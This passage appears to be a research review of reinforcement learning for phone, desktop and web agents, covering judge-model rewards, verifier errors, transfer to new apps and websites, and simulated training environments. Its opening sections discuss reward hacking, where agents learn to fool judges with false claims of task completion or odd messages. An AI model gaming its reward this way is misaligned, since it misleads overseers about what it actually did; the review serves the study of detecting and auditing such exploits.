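In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied which weakness a policy exploits first. They trained a small model on maths problems with a judge model as the only source of reward. Their predictor, exposure, is the rate at which the policy already produces a bad pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. The policy exploited some pattern in 12 of their 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. Such patterns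 were too rare in the original model to study, so Lyu and colleagues first added them to its fine-tuning data. The results are therefore better evidence for the order in which exploits appear than for how often they occur in practice.

If the rule holds for GUI agents, false claims of completion are a more urgent danger than bizarre messages. Suppose an agent stops without saving in 20% of its rollouts and the judge accepts one in ten of those, so the agent gets an undeserved reward in 2% of all rollouts. If a strange message fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only one rollout in 10,000, it earns an undeserved reward in 0.009% of rollouts.

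Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these problems, an exploit is often the only answer in its group that earns a reward, so it gets a large advantage (+2.65 in a group of eight). The same conditions arise in long GUI tasks that the agent nearly always fails.

### Which errors can training tolerate?

Controlled studies of verifier errors come from text tasks, mostly mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about GUI agents. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals. They started with a perfect verifier and planted one kind of error at a time:

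| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejecting correct answers in one format | Slower, because the model first had to abandon that format |
| Accepting answers that were nearly right | Stalled below the normal level |
| Accepting any answer with a certain word | Stalled or collapsed, depending on the word |

By about step 50 of training, the verifier that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer. Nearly all answers then earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. A GUI judge that accepts a completed but unsaved form could stall training in the same way.

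The word's effect depended on what the model wrote along with it. In *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), one word led the model to open its answers politely and then do the arithmetic mostly correctly, and final accuracy was 64.3%. Another led it to write imitation program output with invented numbers, and final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for the perfect verifier. The initial error rate can be tiny in both cases, so measuring it before training gives little warning.

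Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies supports the general pattern, but the tolerance for random errors has limits. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths test when the rewards on 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Errors that only slow learning can also leave a model permanently worse if its training budget is fixed.

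The finding that consistent rejections only slow training may not apply to GUI agents. A model that adds decimals can easily switch to another format, but in the MobileGym experiment, rejecting all but one valid route removed most of the gain from training.

Gupta and Joshi say that no training studies of verification for agents exist yet. Wan and colleagues came close by training GUI agents with different judges, but they didn't plant a known error and track whether the agent learned to trigger it.

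Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record alone, however detailed, can't show whether a verifier is accepting wrong answers. They compare two worlds in which the same verifier gives the same verdicts, but every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The rewards, updates and logs are the same in both, so reward can rise even while the actual success rate falls.

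Someone has to check some of the accepted answers independently. Moya and colleagues use such audits to correct the update itself, and in their experiments this reduced wrongly accepted answers and increased correct ones. To audit a GUI agent, a person could open the files saved in a random sample of accepted rollouts. The sample needs to be fairly large, and the audit needs to be repeated as the policy changes. Even if all 100 rollouts in a sample are genuine, about 3% of all accepted rollouts could still be false positives.

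## Does training carry over to new tasks and new apps?

Suppose an agent has practised adding contacts until it almost never fails. A new instance of the task changes only the details, such as adding Bo Lindqvist instead of Ana Ruiz. A new template is a different kind of task in the same app, such as merging two duplicate contacts. A new app, such as a recipe manager, changes both the screens and the tasks. An agent that has only memorised where to tap could do well on new instances but fail on new templates and new apps.

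Published success rates often mix results on tasks seen in training with results on new tasks. AndroidWorld came without a training set, so some teams trained and tested on the same tasks. Others wrote their own training tasks without checking whether any of them matched the test tasks.

### Smaller gains further from the training tasks

*Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the three kinds of novelty separately. Its benchmark, AndroidWorld-Generalization, divides AndroidWorld's tasks into a training set and a test set for each kind, with similar average difficulty in both. The benchmark leaves out 38 of AndroidWorld's 116 templates because they produce the same task whatever random values the program draws.

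The agent was UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a model that had already learned from recorded GUI tasks by imitation. They trained it with GRPO, using AndroidWorld's check programs for a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each rollout. Each update used two tasks with eight rollouts per task, and a rollout could last up to 20 steps. They also repeated the experiment with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The table shows the gains in percentage points after 500 updates:

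| Test | Training set | Test set | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | 1,149 instances of 78 templates in 17 apps | 234 instances of the same 78 templates | +21.8 | +17.1 |
| New templates | 836 instances of 57 templates in 14 apps | 54 instances of 18 other templates in the same apps | +15.7 | +15.7 |
| New apps | 905 instances of 62 templates in 12 apps | 48 instances of 16 templates in 5 other apps | +8.3 | +8.3 |

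The test score on new templates and new apps levelled off early, while success on the training tasks kept rising, so longer training on the same tasks probably would not have closed the gap.

The order of the results is plausible, but the new-app figure comes from a small sample. A gain of 8.3 points is equivalent to four of the 48 instances. Half of those instances come from one recipe app, Broccoli, while the clock and the audio recorder contribute a single template each. Even if the 48 instances were independent, a success rate of about 27% would have a standard error of roughly 6 points, and they aren't independent, because each template appears three times. PPO's matching result is some evidence that the finding doesn't depend on the algorithm, but PPO was tested on the same five apps, so its result doesn't show whether the finding would hold for others. PPO also did nearly as well on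 new templates as on new instances. The evidence is therefore stronger for a drop on new apps than for a steady decline from new instances to new templates to new apps.

Some of the gain may come from a skill that depends little on the app. Gu and colleagues had to add an "answer" action to the model's prompt so it could respond to questions, and before training the model got none of the question tasks right. Learning to use that action in one app should help in any other, and four of the 16 new-app templates are questions about a to-do list.

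Gu and colleagues also looked at five unseen templates that the agent completed only after training, and matched each to a related template from training. For example, the agent had practised deleting recipes that contain a given ingredient, which involves using the search box, and could then delete recipes by name. In four of the five pairs, both templates seem to come from the same app. In the fifth, they suggest that filling in a contact form helped the agent fill in an expense form. These are interpretations after the fact, since nobody retrained the agent without the related template to see whether it lost the skill.

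The paper's headline gain of 26.1 points comes from a different run, which lasted 2,000 updates and used a curriculum that began with easy tasks and then added harder ones. Success on AndroidWorld rose from 23.0% to 49.1%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points across three sets of test instances. Without the curriculum, it reached 45.1%. The paper calls this an improvement on unseen instances, but the test used all 116 templates, including the 38 not used in training. The gain therefore combines results on new instances of trained templates with results on new templates, and it isn't directly comparable to the gains of 15.7 and 8.3 points from the shorter runs.

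### Practising 32 desktop tasks

On the desktop, the gap between practised and new tasks can be much wider. In *ARPO*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind UI-R1, trained the 7B version of UI-TARS-1.5 on OSWorld tasks with GRPO and a store of past successes. If all eight attempts at a task fail, the algorithm replaces one with a successful rollout of the same task from earlier in training, so that the group contains a success to compare with the failures. Replay can't help with a task the agent has never completed. The store has a fixed size and drops its oldest rollouts first, so that the agent doesn't learn from behaviour too unlike its own.

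To avoid hopeless tasks, Lu and colleagues kept only the 128 that the untrained model completed at least once in 16 attempts. For the transfer experiment, they trained on 32 of these and tested on all 128:

| Model | 32 trained tasks | 96 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| GRPO | 68.8% | 52.1% |
| GRPO with replay (ARPO) | 81.3% | 56.3% |

With replay, the agent completed 12 more of the trained tasks but only one more of the other 96. With plain GRPO, it completed three fewer of the other tasks than the untrained model did. Differences of one and three tasks could be due to chance, so neither method appears to have had much effect on the other tasks.

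The large gain was on the exact tasks the agent had practised, so it doesn't show that the agent could handle new instances of them. One of the paper's examples does look like a general skill. The trained agent clicked the superscript button instead of the subscript button, noticed the mistake and undid it with Ctrl+Z. Correcting mistakes this way ought to help on any task, but the scores on the other tasks show little sign that it did.

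Scores rose by 15.7 points on AndroidWorld's new templates but by only one point on these tasks. Variety in the training tasks is a likely reason, since Gu and colleagues trained on 836 instances of 57 templates. However, the two experiments also differ in model, software and starting score, so comparing them can't establish that variety caused the gap.

Given the transfer result, ARPO's headline gain may not reflect improvement on new tasks. After training on all 128 selected tasks, the model's success rate on all of OSWorld rose from 23.5% to 29.9%. That is about 24 more tasks out of 369, and improvement on the 128 trained tasks could account for all of them. Lu and colleagues don't report results separately for trained and untrained tasks.

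### The same goal in a different app

An agent may fail in a new app because the screens are unfamiliar or because the task is harder. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) separates the two causes by keeping the task and changing only the app. Its benchmark, AnyAppBench, has 100 task templates in ten categories, such as contacts, clocks and calendars. Each template runs in the app that AndroidWorld uses for that category and in several alternatives. For example, "Set an alarm for 6:00 PM" counts as done in any clock app if an alarm for that time exists and is switched on.

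There are 11 original apps, 41 new ones and 520 combinations of task and app. Each task has the same instruction, starting data and success condition in every app, but each combination needs its own check because every app stores its data differently. A person also had to be able to complete the task with the same taps, swipes and typing available to the agent.

Eleven agents completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Two further systems paired a large model with a separate model for locating targets, and they also did worse in the new apps. Just under half of the templates come from AndroidWorld and the rest are new, so the results show the effect of a new task as well as that of a new app:

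| Agent | AndroidWorld tasks, original apps | AndroidWorld tasks, new apps | New tasks, original apps | New tasks, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.4% | 41.8% | 66.6% | 47.8% |
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.7% | 17.7% | 21.4% | 15.7% |
| Average of all 13 | 46.0% | 32.7% | 45.2% | 31.4% |

On average, agents scored almost the same on new tasks in the original apps, but about 13 points lower in new apps. But UI Voyager-4B, a small model trained specifically for GUI control, scored about 31 points lower even on new tasks in the original apps. This drop is consistent with the model being fitted closely to AndroidWorld's own templates, though the benchmark can't confirm that explanation.

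AnyAppBench tests finished agents, and Tran and colleagues point out that only the developers know which apps most of these agents saw in training, so some of the "new" apps may be familiar to some agents. The new apps may also be harder to use. People could complete every task in them, but that doesn't show that the tasks were equally easy. A single agent's success rate also typically varied between new apps with a standard deviation of 20 to 37 points. The 11-point drop therefore measures how unevenly current agents perform across apps. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, someone would have to run the benchmark on the same model before and after that training.

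### Why a list of sub-goals did not help much

An agent might fail in an unfamiliar app because it can't work out what steps to take. To test this, Tran and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro write a short list of sub-goals for each task from the instruction alone, so each task's list was the same in every app. They then ran five agents with and without the lists.

In five of the categories, including contacts and clocks, the lists raised success from 37.8% to 40.9%. The gain was larger in the original apps (6.2 points) than in the new ones (2.3 points). The gap in success between them therefore grew from 14.9 to 18.8 points, although this increase is within the margin of error. In the other five categories, including calendars and notes, the lists lowered success from 18.3% to 14.8%.

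The contact task shows why the lists help so little. A list might tell the agent to open a new contact form, enter the name and number, and save, which the agent probably knew already. It may not know that this app saves with a tick in the corner, or hides the new-contact button in a menu. A general list can also mislead the agent if the app arranges the steps differently, for example by asking where to store the contact before it shows the form. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.1 completed a contact task in the original app, but in another app it couldn't finish saving the contact and marking it as a favourite.

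A second analysis, in which judge models labelled the cause of each failure, only weakly supports this explanation. Gemini attributed 18.3% of failures in the new apps to errors in carrying out actions, compared with 11.3% in the original apps. Qwen, the other judge, labelled failures as errors in locating targets more often in the new apps than in the original ones. But Gemini attributed most failures in both kinds of app to planning, and its labels matched a person's only 45.1% of the time.

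### Practising in the new app

If an agent can't be ready for every app, it could practise in each new one when it first encounters it. Gu and colleagues took the model they had trained for 500 updates on 12 apps and trained it for 50 more updates in the five new apps, using eight task instances per app. Success rose by 10.4 percentage points (five of the 48 test instances) with a separate copy of the model for each app, and by 6.3 points (three instances) with one model for all five.

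The practice tasks used the same 16 templates as the test, with different details. In the clock app, for instance, all eight practice tasks and all three test tasks were to set a timer. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn particular tasks in a new app and repeat them with new details, but not that it can do other kinds of tasks in that app.

The paper calls this few-shot adaptation because it uses few tasks, but if each update used 16 rollouts, as in the main training, the agent made 800 attempts per app.

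*CoAdapt-GUI* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent accumulate written notes about an app while its weights change. Each note covers when it applies, what procedure to follow, what tends to go wrong and how to check the result. A note for a contacts app might include the fact that pressing Back discards the entry, and a instruction to check for the new name in the list. Notes from the training apps can be reused in a new app only after a filter removes app names, button labels and screen positions.

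The method works in rounds:

1. The agent attempts a practice task several times with one or two versions of the notes.
2. The rewards update a rating for each version, much as match results update a chess player's rating.
3. Claude Opus 4.7 compares successful and failed attempts and proposes a revised version, which has to earn its own rating in later rounds.
4. GRPO updates a small set of added weights, while the rest of the model stays fixed.

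In the last step, GRPO compares only attempts that used the same task and notes. Suppose three of four attempts succeed with good notes and one of four succeeds with poor ones. If all eight were in a single group, the attempts with good notes would have an average advantage of +0.5 and those with poor notes −0.5, even though the same model produced them all. Grouping the attempts by notes makes both averages zero.

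Guo and colleagues first repeated Gu and colleagues' test with the same starting model and the same practice tasks. They then built a stricter one, AndroidWorld Plus, in which the practice and test tasks in each new app come from different templates. It uses another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with 12 apps for the initial training and 12 others in the test. The last two columns divide the stricter test by whether the initial training included an app of the same category in the Google Play store:

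| What changes in the new app | Same templates, 48 instances | New templates, 105 attempts | Known category, 54 attempts | New category, 51 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1% | 38.6% | 47.2% | 29.4% |
| Nothing, but with notes from the training apps | 28.8% | 43.3% | 56.5% | 29.4% |
| Weights | 37.5% | 40.0% | 53.7% | 25.5% |
| Notes | 35.0% | 48.1% | 63.9% | 31.4% |
| Notes and weights | 45.0% | 52.9% | 70.4% | 34.3% |

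In the repeated test, the full method leads weights alone by less than four instances. The 45.0% is an average over five runs, while the 37.5% is Gu and colleagues' published figure, which Guo and colleagues didn't reproduce.

The stricter test is more informative, and weight updates alone did poorly on it. The weights-only version gained 1.4 points overall but lost ground in apps from new categories. Even that gain slightly overstates the benefit of the updates, because this version also had the notes from the training apps. It scored 3.3 points lower than the version with those notes and no updates. One possible reason is that it had at most 160 attempts per app, far fewer than the likely 800 in the earlier experiment. Another is that training on a handful of templates fits the model to those templates, as in ARPO.

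Changing the notes worked better, and updating the weights seemed to help once the notes were improving too. An example from the Chrome browser suggests how. Every attempt failed for 11 rounds, but in the twelfth, revised notes raised the success rate to 25%, which gave GRPO both successes and failures to compare.

These notes differ from the sub-goals in AnyAppBench because they draw on attempts in the app itself. They also come from Claude, a much stronger model than the agent, so part of the gain may be due to Claude's help rather than learning from reward. Some of the new templates also closely resemble the practice ones. In the settings app, the agent practised turning Bluetooth on and off and was tested on doing the same with Wi-Fi. In the recipe app, the practice tasks included deleting duplicates, and the tests involved deleting recipes. In apps from new categories, the full method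 gained only 4.9 points, or two to three attempts out of 51.

### Where does the reward come from in a new app?

All of these adaptation experiments relied on AndroidWorld-style check programs. A user who installs a new app has no such program, so the obvious substitute is a judge model.

Gu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in place of the programs that check whether a task succeeded. They trained two copies of the same agent on easy AndroidWorld tasks for 400 updates, one with rewards from the programs and the other with rewards from Gemini, which judged attempts from the screenshots and actions. When both were evaluated with the programs, the first copy had improved by 26.2 points and the second by 11.5. Gemini's rewards were about 10 points higher than the programs' early in training and about 20 points higher by the end, which suggests that the agent was increasingly rewarded for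 failed attempts.

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, had better results with a judge, and their method also does without human-written tasks. The agent starts by clicking around in a program without a goal, then looks through documents collected from the web, such as slides and spreadsheets. GPT-5 reads the records of this exploration and writes 256 tasks. The agent trains on them with GRPO, and GPT-5 then writes 256 more based on how well the agent did:

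- If the agent usually completes a task, GPT-5 makes it longer or adds another skill.
- If it succeeds some of the time, GPT-5 writes tasks that need the same skills in other situations.
- If it nearly always fails, GPT-5 breaks the task into smaller ones.

The reward comes from CUAJudge, which Xue and colleagues designed for this purpose and Wan and colleagues later compared with SeekJudge. It lists the task's requirements, compares the software's state before and after the attempt, and has to cite a screenshot or action as evidence for each requirement. On 288 rollouts from training, its verdicts matched human judgments 93.7% of the time. Its precision was 98.0% in the first round of training, 89.1% in the second and 95.8% in the third, so there was no clear sign that the agent was learning to fool it. But three rounds is a short time for such a weakness to appear, and each precision figure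 comes from only 96 rollouts.

Agents gained between 3 and 29 points in the programs they practised in. The table gives some of the results on tasks from existing benchmarks, which use their own check programs. Impress, Calc and Writer are office programs, KAlgebra is for mathematics, and Celestia is for astronomy:

| Program | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Impress | 31.1% → 40.7% | 27.0% → 39.2% |
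| Calc | 6.5% → 9.0% | 15.3% → 24.2% |
| Writer | | 18.9% → 30.1% |
| KAlgebra | 10.8% → 28.0% | 9.7% → 26.9% |
| Celestia | | 10.1% → 18.2% |

The test tasks are independent of GPT-5's training tasks, so these results are stronger evidence of learning an app than results from practice on the test's own templates would be. The trained agents still failed most of the tasks in every row, so they are far from mastery.

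Practice in one program sometimes helped in another. After training only in KAlgebra, UI-TARS improved from 35.5% to 48.9% in the email program Thunderbird. The percentages imply that the Thunderbird test had only 15 tasks, so the gain was about two tasks. The same agent got slightly worse in Celestia, from 17.2% to 14.2%. Xue and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting, meaning that learning one program didn't destroy an agent's ability to use the others. This is true on average across six programs, where Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 22.0% to 31.7% after practising in five programs one after another.

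UI-TARS scored higher when it was given new tasks to train on. When it kept training on the first 256 Impress tasks, its test score peaked at 34.2% after 75 updates and fell to 32.6% after 225. It reached 36.4% with new tasks chosen without regard to its ability, and 40.7% with new tasks matched to its ability in each round.

Agents can also do worse in a familiar app when the app or its environment changes. Different versions of LibreOffice, a move from Ubuntu to Windows, and a lower screen resolution all reduced success on the same Calc tasks, by as much as 51% of the original rate. Further training under the new conditions raised success by up to 145%. These are relative changes to low scores, so even the largest may amount to a modest number of percentage points.

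A judge supplies the reward but doesn't make practice safe. These agents worked in virtual machines and emulators, but an agent can't safely practise buying things hundreds of times in a real shopping app.

### Practising on copies of commercial apps

One way around this is to build copies of the apps. In *OpenMobile-2*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built working copies of 35 commercial apps, including ones for shopping, travel and messaging, that run in a browser. They added these to MobileGym, the set of simulated apps used in an earlier experiment to compare rewarding one route with rewarding any route. The copies keep track of orders, budgets and bookings, and a program can reset them or check whether an order went through. People compared each copy with the real app and corrected the differences.

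They trained models of 9 and 27 billion parameters in two stages. The models first imitated about 11,600 successful rollouts by Gemini-3.1-Pro, in the copies and in ordinary Android apps. Reinforcement learning on 512 tasks in the simulated apps followed, with this reward:

$$r = v \cdot m \cdot \ell - 0.2\,n - 0.2\,f$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the check program finds that the agent reached the goal without harmful side effects, and 0 otherwise. Some of the apps offer tools, which are commands the agent can call instead of tapping through the screens, and $m$ is 2 if the agent used at least one tool and 1 otherwise. The factor $\ell$ falls from 1 to 0.5 as the agent's output gets very long, $n$ is the number of badly formatted turns, and $f$ is 1 if the agent claims success after failing.

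The tool bonus is a questionable choice for a model that also has to work through the screen. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, four with a tool and four without, and nothing else affects the reward. The attempts with a tool each earn 2, even if they made only one unnecessary call, and the others earn 1. The advantages are then +1 and −1, so GRPO makes the model less likely to repeat the four attempts without a tool, even though they did what the user asked.

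To find out whether the training carries over to real phones, Yan and colleagues used part of SPA-Bench, a set of tasks on physical Android devices:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 25.5% | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| 27B | 31.9% | 57.4% | 59.6% |

Training in emulators and copies clearly helped on real phones, but nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. The percentages in the table are all consistent with a test of 47 tasks. If that was the test's size, reinforcement learning added one task for the larger model and none for the smaller. Reinforcement learning helped more in the original MobileGym, whose apps resemble the training environment, raising the larger model's score from 48.4% to 51.2%. On AndroidWorld, that model's score fell from 80.8% to 79.9%, well within the variation between runs.

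The phone test, SPA-Bench, isn't purely a test of new apps either. Yan and colleagues checked their training tasks for overlap with four other benchmarks but not with this one, and some of its apps may have had counterparts in training.

They tested new apps more directly in an experiment with imitation alone, which kept the training data at 2,000 rollouts and varied the number of apps it came from. With 15 apps, the model completed 60.7% of AndroidWorld tasks in apps it hadn't trained on. With 53 apps, it completed 67.5%. Success in the original 15 apps fell only from 73.7% to 71.4%, although their share of the data had dropped to 39%. None of the reinforcement learning experiments here varied the number of apps while holding the amount of practice fixed, so it remains untested whether agents learn more general skills from reinforcement learning in more apps.

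## Does training carry over to new websites?

A website counts as unseen if the agent never practised on it. Training on one benchmark and testing on another doesn't ensure this, because web benchmarks often share sites. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) describe a likely case in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on ADP, a collection of existing agent datasets. Its success rate rose from 3.0% to 9.1% on WebArena-Lite and from 11.4% to 24.1% on Online-Mind2Web. They attribute the larger gain to overlap, because ADP includes data from Mind2Web, a related set of recorded tasks. The same data slightly lowered a Qwen model's score on Online-Mind2Web, so overlap doesn't guarantee a gain.

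Bai and colleagues therefore hold out websites instead of benchmarks. WebGym, their set of tasks on live websites, combines ten earlier collections, including all 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks. They chose 1,167 test tasks, each on a different website, and removed all training tasks assigned to those websites.

Even this split may not fully separate training sites from test sites. It relies on the site assigned to each task, which GPT-4o chose if the task didn't name one. During training, the agent can open any web address, and its prompt tells it to try another site if it meets a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. So it may have visited some of the test sites while working on training tasks. A new site can also closely resemble one the agent has already used, for example if two shops use the same checkout software.

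### Practice on live websites

WebGym's training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. About half of the tasks are on 20 sites, and the other sites have little more than one task each. Around 80% of the tasks are easy, meaning the judge's rubric has one to three facts to check. Medium tasks have four to six facts, and hard ones have seven or more.

The agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, works from screenshots and clicks at coordinates. Training raised its success rate on the unseen sites from 26.2% to 42.9%, which amounts to about 195 more tasks completed. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gain is too large to be due to chance.

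The training objective is simple:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}[R = 1]\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the judge's verdict on the rollout. The agent imitates successful rollouts and ignores failed ones. Unlike with GRPO, the agent still learns from a task when every attempt succeeds. Bai and colleagues chose this rule because training was more stable, and they expect that also learning from failures would improve the results. The rule also suits live websites, where a shop may show different products on every visit, because it doesn't compare attempts with one another.

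The untrained agent often got stuck repeating an action that had no effect. The filter on repeated actions drops any step that leaves the screenshot unchanged, even if the rollout succeeded. This filter is crude because it also drops a sensible wait for a slow page and keeps a useless click on a page with a moving banner.

The agent also keeps notes, since comparing the prices of two products requires it to remember the first price after leaving that page. Its prompt includes an instruction to write down, at every step, the facts it has found and the parts of the task it has finished. These notes carry over to the next step. Before training, the agent scored slightly lower with this prompt than with the model's standard one (26.2% against 27.4%), but after training it scored 3 points higher.

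Tightening the step limit produced the largest gain of any single change. The original limits were 15, 30 and 45 steps for easy, medium and hard tasks. Cutting them to 10, 20 and 30 raised the score from 38.2% to 42.9%. One explanation is that a tight limit turns long, meandering successes into failures, so the agent no longer imitates them.

| Version | Easy : medium : hard | Highest test score |
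|---|---|---|
| Half of the subject areas removed | 2 : 5 : 3 | 31.0% |
| Without notes | 2 : 5 : 3 | 31.5% |
| Without the unchanged-screen filter | 2 : 5 : 3 | 33.0% |
| All subject areas, notes and filter | 2 : 5 : 3 | 34.5% |
| Medium tasks only | 0 : 1 : 0 | 35.0% |
| Easy tasks only | 1 : 0 : 0 | 36.9% |
| Tasks drawn at random | about 25 : 5 : 1 | 38.2% |
| Tasks drawn at random, tighter step limits | about 25 : 5 : 1 | 42.9% |

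Removing half the subject areas from the training set lowered the agent's score by 3.5 points. Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to reduced variety rather than repetition, because about 150,000 tasks remained and the agent made only 36,000 attempts. But 30% of those attempts were at hard tasks, and the full training set has only about 9,400 hard tasks. On average, the agent would have attempted each hard task about once with the full set and about twice with the reduced set. Some of the drop may therefore come from repetition.

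The paper treats the switch to easy tasks as a test of the number of tasks, since there are many more distinct easy ones. But the switch also changes the difficulty, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of number. The score under the 2 : 5 : 3 mix began to fall after about 36,000 attempts, which is at least consistent with overfitting. Putting medium and hard tasks back in added 1.3 points, or about 15 test tasks, which is a small difference between single runs.

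The paper describes no evaluator other than GPT-4o with the rubric, even for the test. If the agent learned to give answers that GPT-4o wrongly accepts, its test score would rise too. The evaluator checks the claims in the final answer against the screenshots, which guards against one form of this, but people would need to label the trained agent's rollouts to rule it out. Each score is also the highest point on its test curve, which favours lucky checkpoints.

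The comparison with larger models is weak evidence. GPT-4o scored 27.1% and GPT-5 scored 29.8%, but they couldn't give accurate coordinates, so they picked from numbered labels drawn over the buttons and links. GPT-5 attempted only 300 of the test tasks, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

Other teams also train on live websites. *OpenWebRL* (2026) does so with a 4-billion-parameter model. *OpAgent* (2026) reports a test on 87 websites outside its training set, where a judge model rated the trained agent 1.55 points higher on average than Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The rating combines task completion with rollout quality, so it isn't a success rate.

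### Building websites to practise on

Live websites are difficult to train on because some block agents that send too many requests. The share of blocked visits rose during WebGym's training. Bai and colleagues used GPT-4o to detect the blocks and stopped sampling tasks from those sites. Several teams therefore build websites that run on their own machines, where a program can reset everything after each attempt.

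Chae and colleagues use a coding agent based on GPT-5.2 to recreate real sites. The agent receives screenshots of a site and writes a working version, with pages, server code and a database. It then opens this version in a browser, tests it and fixes the faults it finds. The process takes an average of 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 per site. It failed on 39 of 136 sites, often because the agent left out the scripts that start the server. In the copies that people checked, forms and navigation always worked, but search worked only 81% of the time. Sites built around videos or documents are harder to recreate.

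*WEBLICA* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), a project at Apple, uses two other methods. One records a real website's traffic while an agent browses it, then replays the recorded responses during training. Requests often contain a timestamp or session code, so repeating a click can produce a request that doesn't match the recorded one. The system therefore replays each session, identifies the parts that changed and writes rules to ignore them. The team kept 15,600 recordings in which an agent could still complete the task with the network switched off. The agent sees real pages, but it can open only those in the recording.

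In their other method, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, invents sites, writing each one to exercise a particular skill, such as choosing a date or filtering a list. The prompt also specifies a random type of business and a visual style, because without them the sites came out too similar. The 2,560 training sites have 44,227 tasks in total. The sites have no server-side database, so the browser stores things like the contents of a shopping cart.

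A synthetic website can look right but not work properly. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 sites generated by a language model and found that only 48.6% of the tasks on them were possible. One task was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page, the "Add to cart" button added nothing to the cart, and no button could place the order.

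The system uses fixed rules and language models to find faults in a site, repairs first the ones that affect the most other things, and then checks the site again. This raised the share of tasks that could be completed to 94.8%, or 92.9% as measured by a separately written checker that played no part in the repairs. The rare faults that made a task impossible harmed training more than common ones such as placeholder text, because no behaviour could earn the full reward on those tasks.

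*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes WildAWM, a system that simulates a whole personal computer instead of a single site. A coding agent invents a person with a job, contacts and plans, then fills the computer with several days of that person's activity. The resulting messages, files and records are connected to one another and are spread over copies of 15 real websites and eight services that an agent can call without using the screen.

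In one WildAWM task, a technician needs a surge protector for a sports bar's display wall. The agent has to find the approval in a chat, compare specifications from three files and put the right product in an Amazon cart. Two products have the same listed specifications, so the agent must tell them apart by their photos. It then has to write a note and message a colleague. Other copied websites don't test tasks like this, where the information needed for one step is elsewhere on the computer. GPT-6 Astra completes only about 60% of WildAWM's tasks.

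### Rewards from the site's own data

A developer who controls a website can let a program read its data. Chae and colleagues generate such a program for each task. In one task, the agent must find the name and price of the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio. The program looks up the answer in the site's database, and the agent succeeds if its answer matches.

The check can still be wrong. Four graduate students examined a sample of 30 tasks and found that the check was correct for 76%. The most common fault was that resetting a site filled its database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer applied. Rerunning the program that looks up the answer fixes this.

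Kar and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge on both their recorded and invented sites, and it agreed with people 88% of the time. The two samples differ, so these figures don't show which method is better, but a faulty program isn't automatically better than a judge model.

Zhang and colleagues use the site's data to reward each step:

$$r_k = \mathbb{1}[\text{task complete}] + 0.5\,\big(\Psi_{k+1} - \Psi_k\big) - 0.2\,\epsilon_k - 0.01$$

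$\Psi$ is the weighted share of the task's conditions that currently hold, and $\epsilon_k$ is 1 if the site rejects a change to its data and 0 otherwise. The final term is a small penalty for each step. The mouse task has five conditions: the agent has visited the right product, its price is low enough, it is in the cart, the checkout form is valid, and the order has gone through. If they have equal weight, an agent that completes the purchase in 12 steps earns 1 + 0.5 − 0.12 = 1.38. An agent that stops after 11 steps without placing the order earns 0.4 − 0.11 = 0.29.

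This is close to the safe form of bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell described, except that the agent keeps the credit for whatever it had achieved by the end of a failed attempt.

WildAWM gives most of its reward for completing the task. A malformed action ends the attempt with a reward of −1. An attempt without one earns 1 if it passes all the task's checks, and otherwise earns 0.1 times the share of checks it passes. The task with the surge protector has four checks, so passing three of them earns 0.075.

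GRPO magnifies this small reward when no attempt in the group succeeds. If one of four attempts earns 0.075 and the others earn 0, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, the same as if the best attempt had completed the task. The low weight limits the reward's effect only when the group also contains a full success.

Wang and colleagues test each checking program before using it. Agents built from several models attempt the task six times, three of them with a hint. The program's verdict must match those of two judge models on all six attempts, and the program must report failure if nobody has touched the computer. At least one attempt must succeed, but if all three attempts without a hint succeed, the task is too easy and is rejected. Finally, the researchers tell one judge that its verdict was wrong and reject the task if the judge changes its verdict.

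Because of these requirements, generating one accepted task takes about 70 million input tokens on average. The finished programs agreed with the majority of the judges on 95% of 100 sampled attempts.

### Does practice on copies help on real websites?

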